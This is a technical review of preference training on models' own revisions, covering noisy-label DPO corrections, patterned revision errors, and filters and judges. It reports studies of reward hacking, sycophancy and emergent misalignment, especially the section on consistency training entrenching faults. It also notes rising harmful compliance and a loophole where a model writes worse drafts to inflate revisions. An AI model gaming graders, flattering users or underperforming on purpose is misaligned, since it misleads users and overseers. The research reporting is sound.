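Flipping labels hurt performance much more on summaries than on general instructions. Without added flips, conservative DPO scored 14.3 points lower than ordinary DPO on instructions and 4.6 points lower on summaries, while robust DPO scored 3.6 and 2.0 points lower. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, robust DPO was barely ahead of ordinary DPO on instructions but 10.8 points ahead on summaries.

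The added flips can't explain ROPO's 22-point lead on unflipped summaries. Liang and colleagues take the lead as a sign that the original dataset contains many wrong labels. Part of it may also come from the new pairs that ROPO generates. The new loss had a more modest benefit without filtering or new pairs. With Mistral on the instruction task, it scored 1.4 points below ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped and 3.7 points above it when 40 per cent were.

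Conservative DPO did badly in other tests too. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogue with 20, 30 and 40 per cent of labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO. In all six settings, conservative DPO lost more comparisons than it won, by 9 to 24 percentage points, while robust DPO won more than it lost, by 22 to 41 points.

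Robust DPO had its best result on an easy task. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs. They kept only pairs with clearly different sentiment, so the labels were unambiguous before they flipped 40 per cent of them. A sentiment classifier scored the trained models' reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83, and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels.

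Qu and colleagues also tested a method of their own, in which a small network learns how much weight to give each pair. The method needs neither $\varepsilon$ nor any clean labels. The network learns weights that keep the main model's preferences stable when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. The method beat ordinary DPO by 24 to 61 points, but it was poor at identifying wrong labels when there were many. On dialogue, with 20 per cent of labels flipped, correctly labelled pairs had an average weight of 0.54 and flipped ones 0.39. At 40 per cent, the weights were 0.52 and 0.50, and the method's lead over robust DPO almost disappeared. They didn't test whether the method makes results worse when no labels are flipped.

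Cho and colleagues ran their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B with up to 30 per cent of labels flipped. The table gives each method's percentage win rate against ordinary DPO trained without added flips.

| Method | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

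These figures come from one training run per setting and only 80 questions, so each has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO at 30 per cent could easily be chance, and so could the better scores at 20 per cent than at 10. RE-PO's decline is less likely to be chance, although Cao and colleagues reported gains of up to 7 points from their method on other models. The paper also lists a baseline called rDPO, but its citation is for a method that corrects for answer length, so those scores can't be used to judge robust DPO.

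With a larger Qwen model and a dataset that has comparatively clean labels, PLC-DPO tied with ordinary DPO at 50.0 per cent, while ROPO won only 25.9 per cent of comparisons against DPO. When Cho and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels, PLC-DPO won 72.3 per cent and ROPO won 69.3 per cent against DPO trained on the same flipped data. A developer who doesn't know whether the labels are bad takes a much larger risk with ROPO than with PLC-DPO, at least on that dataset. On a second dataset, both methods roughly tied with DPO when the labels were clean.

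### Whether revision errors are random flips

The random-flip model assumes that one answer in each pair is better, but in most of the pairs in Zhang's full counts, both answers were right or both were wrong. Of these methods, only PLC-DPO treats such ties separately. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of a dataset with pairs of equally scored answers, PLC-DPO won 68.5 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while RE-PO won 51.6 per cent.

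For the pairs that do have a better answer, the corrections assume that most labels are right, even in methods that don't take $\varepsilon$ as an input. In RE-PO's equations, a reliable labeller and a model with one set of preferences fit the data equally as well as an unreliable labeller and a model with the opposite preferences. RE-PO selects between them by starting $\eta$ at one half or above. PLC-DPO takes its initial direction from ordinary DPO, which follows the majority of labels. Wherever revision lowers accuracy, that majority is wrong, and these methods would tend to treat the correct labels as errors.

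The corrections that use a single $\varepsilon$ also assume that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. With revisions, that chance depends on how often the draft was already right. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of 1,000 easy questions and 60 per cent of 1,000 hard ones correctly, and revision has a harm rate of 3 per cent and a recovery rate of 40 per cent on both. The easy questions produce about 29 harmful flips and 20 recoveries, and the hard ones 18 and 160. About 20 per cent of the decisive labels are wrong across the whole dataset, but the rate is 10 per cent on the hard questions and 59 per cent on the easy ones. On the easy questions, robust DPO with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2 would therefore push the model further towards the wrong answer, moving the ideal gap from −0.32 to −0.54 for a true preference of 0.95.

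## What happens when the wrong labels share a pattern

Randomly flipped labels push a model in different directions on different pairs, so much of their effect cancels out. Assumed labels always favour the revision, so any habit of the reviser predicts the label, whether or not it improves the answer. The reviser might write longer answers, add hedges, refuse more often or insert needless checks into code. A model trained on these pairs can lower its loss by learning the same habit.

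Revisions are often longer than their drafts, but *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) found that when a model rephrased its own correct solutions, the new versions were typically shorter. Training on pairs built from those rephrasings would teach a model to write shorter solutions.

### A worked example with longer revisions

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 900 are tied, 70 are recoveries and 30 are harmful flips. In each group, 80 per cent of the revisions are longer than their drafts. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model's margin between the chosen and rejected answers depend only on correctness and length:

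$$m = a\,c + b\,\ell$$

Here $c$ is 1 if only the chosen answer is correct, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 if both or neither are correct. $\ell$ is 1 if the chosen answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$.

In the tied pairs, only length can lower the loss. The chosen answer is longer in 720 of them and shorter in 180, so the best value of $b$ is $\log(720/180)$, or 1.39. In the decisive pairs, the chosen answer is correct 70 times and incorrect 30 times, which gives $a = \log(70/30)$, or 0.85. Because revisions are equally likely to be longer in all three groups, these two values also minimise the loss over the whole dataset.

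The table compares this with random errors on the same texts. In the random case, a coin flip labels each tied pair, and 30 per cent of the decisive labels are wrong regardless of length.

| Labels | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Chance of preferring a longer wrong answer to a shorter right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0.85 | 0 | 30% |
| Revision always chosen | 0.85 | 1.39 | 63% |

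Both datasets have the same label error rate on decisive pairs, but only the second teaches the model to prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one. With 100 times as many pairs, the sampling error in $b$ would shrink about tenfold, so estimates of $b$ would fall closer to 0 under random errors and closer to 1.39 under assumed labels.

Discarding the ties wouldn't help in this example, because the chosen answer is also longer in 80 of the 100 decisive pairs. Corrections for random flips could make matters worse. On the tied pairs, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 10 per cent would raise the length weight from 1.39 to 1.95, because it treats some of the 180 shorter revisions as labelling mistakes. Methods that look for low-margin pairs would flag the same 180 pairs.

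A real model can respond to many more than two features, and a real reviser's habits vary with the prompt. But DPO can amplify a consistent difference far beyond its size in the training pairs, as it did when Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs with two and three headings and it wrote 81 headings.

### Models with known faults, trained on their own revisions

A model's revisions can also repeat a fault that the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute and published the results at the machine-learning conference ICML. They gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults by fine-tuning them on flawed examples:

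- Reward hacking means exploiting weaknesses in how work is graded, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows narrow training, in this case on material such as risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a question about greatest common divisors. The training examples only showed users who were right.
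- Spurious correlation means relying on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambiance.

Each faulty model then wrote answers to new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers. With self-refinement, the model wrote a draft, was told to review and improve it, and wrote a final version. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the final version without comparing that version with the draft. The model therefore learned to imitate revisions that were assumed to be improvements, so the study doesn't test training on preference pairs.

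Africa and Mani compared self-refinement with six other methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. Four of them, like self-refinement, generate training answers. One picks the answer the model is most confident in, one picks the best of several answers produced by different sampling procedures, one keeps an answer only if it agrees with an answer in another format, and one attaches the model's own score to the answer. The other two methods train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue, one by matching its output and the other by matching its internal activity.

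In plain self-training, a control, the model wrote one answer and learned from it without revision or selection. The table covers models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and shows the share of runs in which the fault became less common, with the average change in percentage points in brackets.

| Fault | Self-refinement | Plain self-training | Range for the four other answer-generating methods |
|---|---|---|---|
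| Reward hacking | 80% (−11.6) | 70% (−7.1) | 40 to 80% |
| Emergent misalignment | 76% (−5.3) | 80% (−0.8) | 38 to 74% |
| Spurious correlation | 48% (+0.1) | 40% (+1.2) | 28 to 61% |
| Sycophancy | 24% (+7.8) | 30% (−0.7) | 12 to 42% |

Self-refinement usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but sycophancy fell in only about a quarter of runs (43 of 174 across all seven methods and all model sizes). This is strong evidence that sycophancy generally doesn't fall, although many of the runs start from the same models and so aren't fully independent. The evidence for self-refinement alone is weaker. None of its results passes the stricter threshold that Africa and Mani set to account for 28 comparisons, and its effect on sycophancy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points.

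#### Refinement or just self-training

Much of the improvement comes from plain self-training, which reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as often as self-refinement did. A model can therefore lose some faults just by learning from its own answers to new prompts. Africa and Mani do report that self-refinement reduced reward hacking significantly more than self-training did.

On average, sycophancy rose 7.8 points with refinement and fell 0.7 points in the control, which suggests that refinement made the difference. But when Africa and Mani matched runs by model and random seed, the gap between the two methods was not statistically significant. The unmatched averages also cover different models, because the control left out the 20-billion-parameter one. The control also always used the model's most probable wording, whereas the refined answers involved some random sampling.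 Africa and Mani think sampling is less of a concern for self-refinement because its draft also used the most probable wording, but the model learned from the refined version, which involved sampling.

They attribute the contrast between the faults to how consistently each one appears. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Training answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. A fault that looks the same in every answer gives training a consistent direction, much like the length habit in the worked example. The comparison fits that account, but it covers only two faults and doesn't establish the cause.

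Earlier training to follow instructions offered some protection against sycophancy. Averaged over the five answer-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained version.

Results differed for larger models with 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking rose by 23 points on average and did not fall in any of the ten runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Each method had only two runs at that size, but the results are a reason not to assume that a benefit seen in a small model carries over to a large one.

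Training also had a harmful effect outside the four faults. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with forbidden requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The main text describes this as an increase in harmful compliance. One appendix passage describes higher scores as safer, which contradicts both the main text and the caption of the accompanying figure.

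### The collapse of a small constitutional model

A habit can spread even if it doesn't resemble a fault in the original model. One possible example is the constitutional Llama 3-8B model, which repeated its closing sentences. Xue Zhang traced the repetition to emojis in the revisions. Constitutional training had made the model safer, with attacks succeeding 42 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a version without it. But its average score in two-turn conversations fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10.

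Most of that drop came in the second turn, where the score fell by 1.0 point, compared with 0.2 in the first. Endless closing sentences could plausibly hurt the second turn more, since they would already be in the conversation before the second question, but Zhang didn't test this.

According to Zhang, the model learned repetition from the emojis and applied it to whole sentences. A larger model would be better at telling decoration from content, which would explain why Anthropic's model, with about 52 billion parameters, avoided the problem. Zhang suggested having another model clean the revisions first.

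The collapse appeared in the final model, after a round of DPO on about 5,000 pairs, so DPO could also have caused or amplified it. Results from one small model are also not enough to support Zhang's broader suggestion that self-improvement emerges only at larger sizes.

### From counted errors to preference training

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, come closer to tracing how revision errors affect DPO training. They used puzzles with a single checkable solution, about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The same model solved each puzzle, criticised its solution and revised it for up to four rounds.

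In a sample of 100 puzzles, one revision step by Gemma 3 4B broke 12 of 59 correct answers, a harm rate of 20 per cent, and fixed 27 of 41 incorrect ones, a recovery rate of 66 per cent. If a pipeline labelled all of these revisions as better, it would be wrong about 12 of the 39 that changed whether the answer was correct, or 31 per cent. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 46 per cent. The 1-billion-parameter model broke and fixed nearly equal numbers of answers, especially on harder puzzles.

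Instead of assuming labels, Qi and colleagues used the model as its own verifier and kept a pair only if it classified the earlier answer as incorrect and the later one as correct. The 4-billion-parameter model was a poor verifier. In a separate test, it accepted 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 incorrect ones. If the classifications of a draft and its revision were independent, the filter would keep about 20 per cent of the pairs that went from correct to incorrect and 30 per cent of those that went from incorrect to correct. That would lower the label error rate only from 31 to about 23 per cent.

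They then trained each model with DPO on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The last column shows the result when an answer key, not the model, labelled the training answers.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After training on revision pairs | After training with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
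| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Among the Gemma models, the smallest gained nothing and the largest came close to the result with true labels, as one would expect if the pairs are useful only when recoveries clearly outnumber harmful flips. Size doesn't explain everything, since Qwen gained much less than the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The gap between the last two columns doesn't cleanly measure the harm from wrong labels, because the answer key was used to label separate attempts instead of revisions.

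In a related test, Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on general reasoning problems, using pairs of independent answers that the model itself had judged. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs brought clear gains, but at 40,000 the gains tapered off and scores on two tests fell. They suspect that redundant pairs and verifier errors caused this. A shared pattern in those errors would have the same effect, though the researchers didn't look for one.

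*ARIES* does train on assumed labels, always treating the last revision as better than the first draft. After two rounds of training, accuracy on the MATH test without revision rose from 38.3 per cent to 39.5 per cent with assumed labels, and to 48.7 per cent with labels from a reward model. With assumed labels, the benefit of letting the model revise its answers also shrank between the first and second rounds. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels, but they didn't count how many labels were wrong.

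None of these studies counts the errors in a set of revision pairs, trains one model on those pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with corrected labels, and compares the two. The claim that patterned revision errors do more damage than random ones at the same rate is therefore an inference from the form of the DPO loss and from experiments in which models picked up other consistent differences. A direct test would also need a third model, trained on the same texts with an equal number of random errors, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the error rate.

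### Revisers that never see good work

Some revisers change good drafts because their training contained only bad ones. The clearest evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its answers to mathematics problems. In one method, they fine-tuned the model on records of its own two attempts at a problem, keeping only those in which a wrong first attempt became right. In another, they paired wrong answers with separately written right ones. They also tested each method with added examples in which both attempts were correct.

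The harm and recovery rates below are calculated from their published results.

| Training examples | First-attempt accuracy | Second-attempt accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Successful corrections and correct-to-correct examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
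| Wrong answers paired with right ones, and correct-to-correct examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on successful corrections made the model slightly more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Adding examples in which correct work stayed correct cut the harm rate from 35.4 to 4.1 per cent but also halved the recovery rate. With the other method, the same addition stopped the model from changing any answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

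The model in the fourth row had also seen only wrong drafts, yet its harm rate was just 6.9 per cent. Kumar and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models often made no edits at all, so a model can become cautious without being shown good drafts. Training on flawed drafts therefore doesn't always make a model revise too freely, although it did here when the drafts were paired with successful corrections. It also did in the earlier experiment, where a reviser trained on chains of wrong answers spoiled 38 per cent of correct ones.

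A second problem was that models learned to correct the mistakes in the training set but became worse at correcting their own new ones. Kumar and colleagues' alternative, SCoRe, avoids a fixed set of drafts by using reinforcement learning on attempts the model writes during training. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplements the method, describes two stages:

1. The model answers a question, reads that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. Only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would write.
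2. Both answers earn rewards for being correct. Kumar and colleagues' version adds a bonus for progress between the two.

Since the model's first answers are sometimes right, it gets practice at leaving right answers unchanged. With SCoRe, a second attempt went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. The share of all problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 per cent. So 14.4 of the 15.6 points of improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers.

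#### Rewards for leaving good work alone

Later methods explicitly train the model to preserve correct answers. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) begins with fine-tuning on two kinds of example. If the first answer is wrong, a critique and a correction follow. If it is right, it is followed only by a critique confirming it, which teaches the model to stop.

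Reinforcement learning then improves the first answer and the critique before turning to the revision. The revision reward ranks four outcomes, from best to worst:

1. A wrong answer becomes right.
2. A wrong answer stays wrong.
3. A right answer stays right after a needless revision.
4. A right answer becomes wrong.

Making no revision scores zero, and the last three outcomes carry penalties. Even a needless revision that does no damage therefore scores lower than a failed attempt to fix a real mistake.

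Over eight tests, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 43.6 to 48.0 per cent, compared with 46.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 24.7 to 34.3 per cent, compared with 31.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning. These are final scores, so the gains could come from better first answers as well as safer revisions.

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a code revision that passes more tests and penalises one that passes fewer. An unchanged score earns a bonus if the program already passes every test and a penalty if it doesn't. Removing these rewards lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 52.2 to 39.2 per cent, but by only about one point on HumanEval. The model produced these scores by writing a single answer without reviewing it, so they can't show whether its reviews preserve working code. When allowed to review, the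 model did so exactly once on each of the 164 HumanEval problems, so it hadn't learned to skip the review when a program already worked.

Other recent training methods still concentrate on flawed work. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) builds its correction pairs entirely from wrong reasoning steps and labels a corrected continuation as better than one that carries on from the mistake. *ManimCode* (2026) trains a model to write programs for educational animations and uses a check to stop good drafts before they reach the reviser. It gives no reward for near-copies of drafts that fail the check, to discourage trivial changes. If the check wrongly flags a good draft, the reviser earns nothing for leaving it alone, though a rewrite that breaks the animation scores −1.

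## Filters that reject a bad revision before training

A developer can keep a reviser's mistakes out of a dataset without retraining the reviser. The developer can use what Zhang calls a gate, which decides from the draft alone whether to revise it, or an acceptance policy, which decides whether to accept a revision after it is written. A gate saves the compute that the skipped revisions would have used, but only an acceptance policy can compare the draft with its revision.

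### Deciding before the revision exists

Zhang's gates are small classifiers trained on questions with known answers. Once trained, a gate predicts whether revision will help or harm. It has no access to the right answer, so it relies on signals such as the model's confidence in its draft and whether a program could read the draft's answer. The table shows accuracy under three policies.

| Model and task | Keep every draft | Revise every draft | Use the gate |
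|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

With the gate, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.2 points instead of losing 8.5. Among the revisions the gate allowed, most assumed labels on decisive pairs would therefore have been right instead of wrong.

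The gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B lost a 27.6-point gain, most likely because it blocked nearly every revision. That gain may not have reflected better reasoning, but the DeepSeek gate also lost more than half of its model's gain. Llama's gate does much better than keeping every draft but only 0.6 points better than accepting every revision, so a gate needs to be compared with both policies.

Zhang also used a selector to pick one of the three policies for each combination of model and task. The selected policy still scored below the unrevised drafts in 10 of 82 combinations. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because it can't be confirmed from the surviving records that every gate was tested on questions that weren't used to build it.

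The gates were also designed for accuracy, which counts a harmful flip and a recovery equally. Someone building a dataset may prefer losing several good revisions to admitting one bad one. Zhang's equations include a weight for this preference, but the experiments didn't vary it.

The model can also make the decision itself. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to write a draft, check it against a list of principles and output either KEEP or REVISE, all in one response. Training had two stages:

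1. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples in which it had written the draft and GPT-4.1 had written the critique, the decision and any revision. They set the mix at two REVISE examples for every KEEP.
2. Reinforcement learning then used a judge's comparisons. One set the revision against the model's own draft, and another set that draft against an answer from the model before training. Winning both earned an extra reward.

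The second comparison closes a loophole. Without it, a model could make its revisions look good by writing worse drafts.

A judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the same models following a prompted version of the procedure in 66.8 to 86.9 per cent of comparisons. But the trained models chose REVISE more than 90 per cent of the time, so the KEEP option filtered out very little. Many drafts may have needed work, since the test prompts were partly adversarial, and the two-to-one training mix probably also raised the REVISE rate. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show how many good drafts the models rewrote needlessly. The models also relied on their own opinion of the draft, whereas the gate that Mao and colleagues tested required new evidence before an agent could undo verified work.

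### Accepting a revision because it passes tests

For code, a pipeline can keep only revisions that pass the tests when the draft fails them. The resulting label is only as good as the tests, which are often poor. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a check of 17,861 coding tasks whose tests had already passed an automated validation. A model judge wrote trial patches for each task and ran them through the scorer used in training. It rejected 30.0 per cent of the tasks because their tests were too loose, which would let bad revisions into the dataset, and 17.6 per cent because their tests were too restrictive, which would exclude good ones.

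Without tests, a developer can have a model write a reference program and compare outputs, but the reference may also be wrong. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate references for each problem and runs each on a large set of random inputs. It records whether each candidate agrees with the most common output for every input. A statistical model originally designed for unreliable human annotators then estimates how reliable each candidate is, and only the most reliable one is used to create the tests.

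With GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, this method cut the average number of misleading reports about already correct programs to 14.0, from 113.2 under an earlier self-correction method. Its statistical model assumes that errors in different candidate programs are independent. But programs from one language model may all contain the same misreading of the problem, and their agreement would then look like reliability.

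#### The fix-guided filter

Jin and Chen's filter, from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), uses a proposed fix as evidence about whether the original program needed one:

1. A reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix.
2. The filter runs both versions on the available tests and on extra inputs generated by a model.
3. If the original passes and the fix fails, or if the two behave identically, the filter overturns the rejection and keeps the original.
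4. If the original fails and the fix passes, or if the two give different outputs on an extra input, the rejection stands.

In the original study, this cut the average false rejection rate by more than half on every benchmark. Farrag reran the filter on the audited Python programs using several sets of tests.

| Tests given to the filter | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
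| No filter | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Released tests, with the MBPP checks never called | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| Hidden tests | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Examples printed in the task | 8.5% | 1.2% |

With the hidden tests, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections, or 31.8 per cent. In 39 of the 62, the fix behaved exactly like the original, and in 23 it failed where the original didn't. The filter also wrongly overturned 11 correct rejections, which in a revision pipeline would mean keeping a buggy draft and discarding its rewrite. With the released tests, it wrongly overturned 19. Eight of those were on MBPP, where the filter relied on checks that never ran.

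Incorrect labels partly explain the low share of overturned rejections. In 82 of the cases where the rejection stood, the fix and the original program, which had been labeled correct, gave different outputs. The input was valid under the requirement in 64 of these cases, and the requirement supported the fix's output in 57 and the original's in 2. After Farrag excluded the programs now known to be defective, the filter had overturned 30 of 58 false rejections.

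The examples printed in the task worked about as well as the hidden tests, because most of the overturned rejections came from comparing the two versions on generated inputs. That comparison is easy to add to a pipeline because it doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. It can show that an edit changed nothing, in which case the pair is a tie and a developer can safely drop it. When the outputs differ, someone still has to work out which one is right.

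### Requiring a higher score

A judge can also score each version separately. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gives each solution a single score from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. Only solutions below 0.4 go to the reviser, so most good drafts are not revised. The pipeline keeps only refinements that score higher and stops once a solution reaches 0.6. By this measure, 87.8 per cent of refinement attempts succeeded within three rounds.

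The scores correlate at 0.85 with true correctness and only 0.23 with length. But the first figure comes from solutions of very different quality, so it is weaker evidence that the judge can rank two versions of the same flawed solution.

The rule can also accept a revision that is no better than the draft, because the judge's scores vary by chance. Suppose a draft deserves 0.45 but the judge gives it 0.38, which is below the threshold. A rewrite of the same quality will probably score above 0.38 and count as an improvement. Each additional round of revision is another chance for this error. Requiring a minimum rise, or scoring the draft a second time before comparing, should reduce the problem, but would also reject some small, real improvements.

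### Refine-n-Judge

Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, put a direct comparison inside the revision loop. The same model, such as Llama-3.3-70B, does all the work:

1. It writes feedback on the current answer and then a refined answer.
2. It receives both answers, scores each for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, and picks the one with the higher total. The system alternates which answer comes first.
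3. If the refined answer wins, it becomes the current answer and the loop repeats.
4. If the current answer wins, the loop stops and keeps it. There is also a limit of ten rounds.

The output is a chain of answers, each beating the one before. Each chain could supply preference pairs, but Cayir and colleagues used only its last answer, for supervised fine-tuning.

The paper reports that GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to those of refinement without a judge 74 per cent of the time. But its detailed results start at about 50 per cent after one or two rounds, when the two methods have had little time to diverge, and reach at most 72.5 per cent. Without the judge, the quality of later answers fluctuated, and the version after nine rounds beat the version after six in only 40 per cent of comparisons.

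They then applied the method to about 78,000 examples from the Tulu instruction dataset and fine-tuned two models on the original answers and on the refined ones. Each arrow runs from the model trained on the original answers to the one trained on the refined answers.

| Model | GPT-4 prefers the model trained on refined data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6% | 34.8 → 37.5 | 6.9 → 7.5 |
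| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.5% | 51.7 → 54.3 | 8.4 → 8.6 |

Three other judges gave win rates between 62.1 and 72.1 per cent. The abstract reports a higher win rate, over 74 per cent, and a 19 per cent increase on MT-Bench. The 19 per cent matches a comparison with the 8B model before any fine-tuning (6.3 to 7.5). Compared with the model trained on the original data, the increase is about 9 per cent.

These gains show that the refined answers were better training material than the originals, as rated by other models. They don't show how much the judging step contributed, because nobody fine-tuned a model on refinements that had skipped it. Almost all of the evidence also consists of models' ratings of model output. Llama refined and judged the answers and GPT-4 scored the results, so a preference shared by both models, such as one for confident and well-organised answers, would count as quality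 at every stage. The main exception is the task of forming acronyms from titles, which has a definite standard of success. The method reached 81.2 per cent on that task, compared with 74.8 for a single attempt.

GPT-4 also preferred the method's answers to the best of ten independent attempts 98.4 per cent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with Verma's results for code, which was scored by tests and where fresh attempts did at least as well as repair. The tasks and models differ, but some of the gap may come from GPT-4 favouring polished answers.

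Cayir and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by repeating each comparison ten times in random order. The judge always preferred the first refinement to the original answer. Agreement with its earlier verdicts fell to 80 per cent within four refinements, and to nearly 50 per cent in the comparison that ended the chain, so the decision to stop is close to random. This does little harm to the final answer if the two versions are about equally good, but it makes pairs from late in a chain much less reliable than the pair of first and last answers.

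### How many bad revisions get through

Any filter that makes mistakes leaves some bad revisions in the data. Let $b$ be the share of revisions that are bad before filtering, $f$ the chance that the filter accepts a bad one, and $t$ the chance that it accepts a good one. The accepted revisions consist of $bf$ bad ones and $(1-b)t$ good ones, so the share that is still bad is

$$b' = \frac{bf}{bf + (1-b)\,t}$$

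Suppose 250 of 1,000 revisions are bad, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The filtered data then contains 675 good revisions and 75 bad ones, so 10 per cent of it is bad. If the judge accepts 60 per cent of the bad revisions instead, the filtered data contains 150 of them, or about 18 per cent, which is not much better than the original 25 per cent.

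Dividing the bad share by the good share gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{b'}{1-b'} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{f}{t}$$

A judge's effect on the share of bad revisions depends only on the ratio of its two acceptance rates. A stricter judge that accepts 45 per cent of good revisions and 15 per cent of bad ones also leaves a set that is 10 per cent bad, but with half as much data. Adding a second judge with the first judge's error rates would lower the bad share from 10 to 3.6 per cent, but only if the two judges' mistakes were independent.

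The acceptance rate is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. The first judge in the example accepts 75 per cent of the revisions, which equals the share that are good, but it accepts 75 bad revisions and rejects 75 good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a judge with the same two error rates overstates the share of good answers when it is below 75 per cent and understates it when it is above.

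Some real judges are much worse than the ones in the example. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on model-written feedback about 366 incorrect student programs. The judges recognised more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid items. If a quarter of revisions were bad and a judge had those rates, at least 20 per cent of the revisions it accepted would still be bad. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same tendency in its three best small judges, which made roughly 60 to 65 per cent of their errors by accepting a wrong answer.

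Judges that compare two answers vary just as widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on JudgeBench, 350 hard pairs labelled for objective correctness. Agreement with the labels ranged from 64.5 per cent for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a judge is right on a share $q$ of decisive pairs, regardless of which version is better, then $f$ is $1-q$ and $t$ is $q$. On Llama-3.1-70B's BoolQ revisions, 56.6 per cent of the assumed labels on decisive pairs are wrong. If the judges did as well there as on JudgeBench, about 42 per cent of the labels remaining after filtering would be wrong with the weakest judge and about 5 per cent with the strongest.

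Accuracy also depends on the information the judge is given. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), repeated feedback from judges without the relevant evidence made answers worse each round. More information didn't always help. On GSM8K, feedback from a Gemini judge given the problem still lowered accuracy, while a check against the answer key raised it by 3 points. A Claude Haiku judge given the same information as Gemini did better than the answer-key check, which shows only that an answer is wrong, not why. These judges gave feedback rather than filtering revisions, but a mistaken complaint about correct arithmetic could also lead a filter to reject a good revision.

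### Length, position and self-preference

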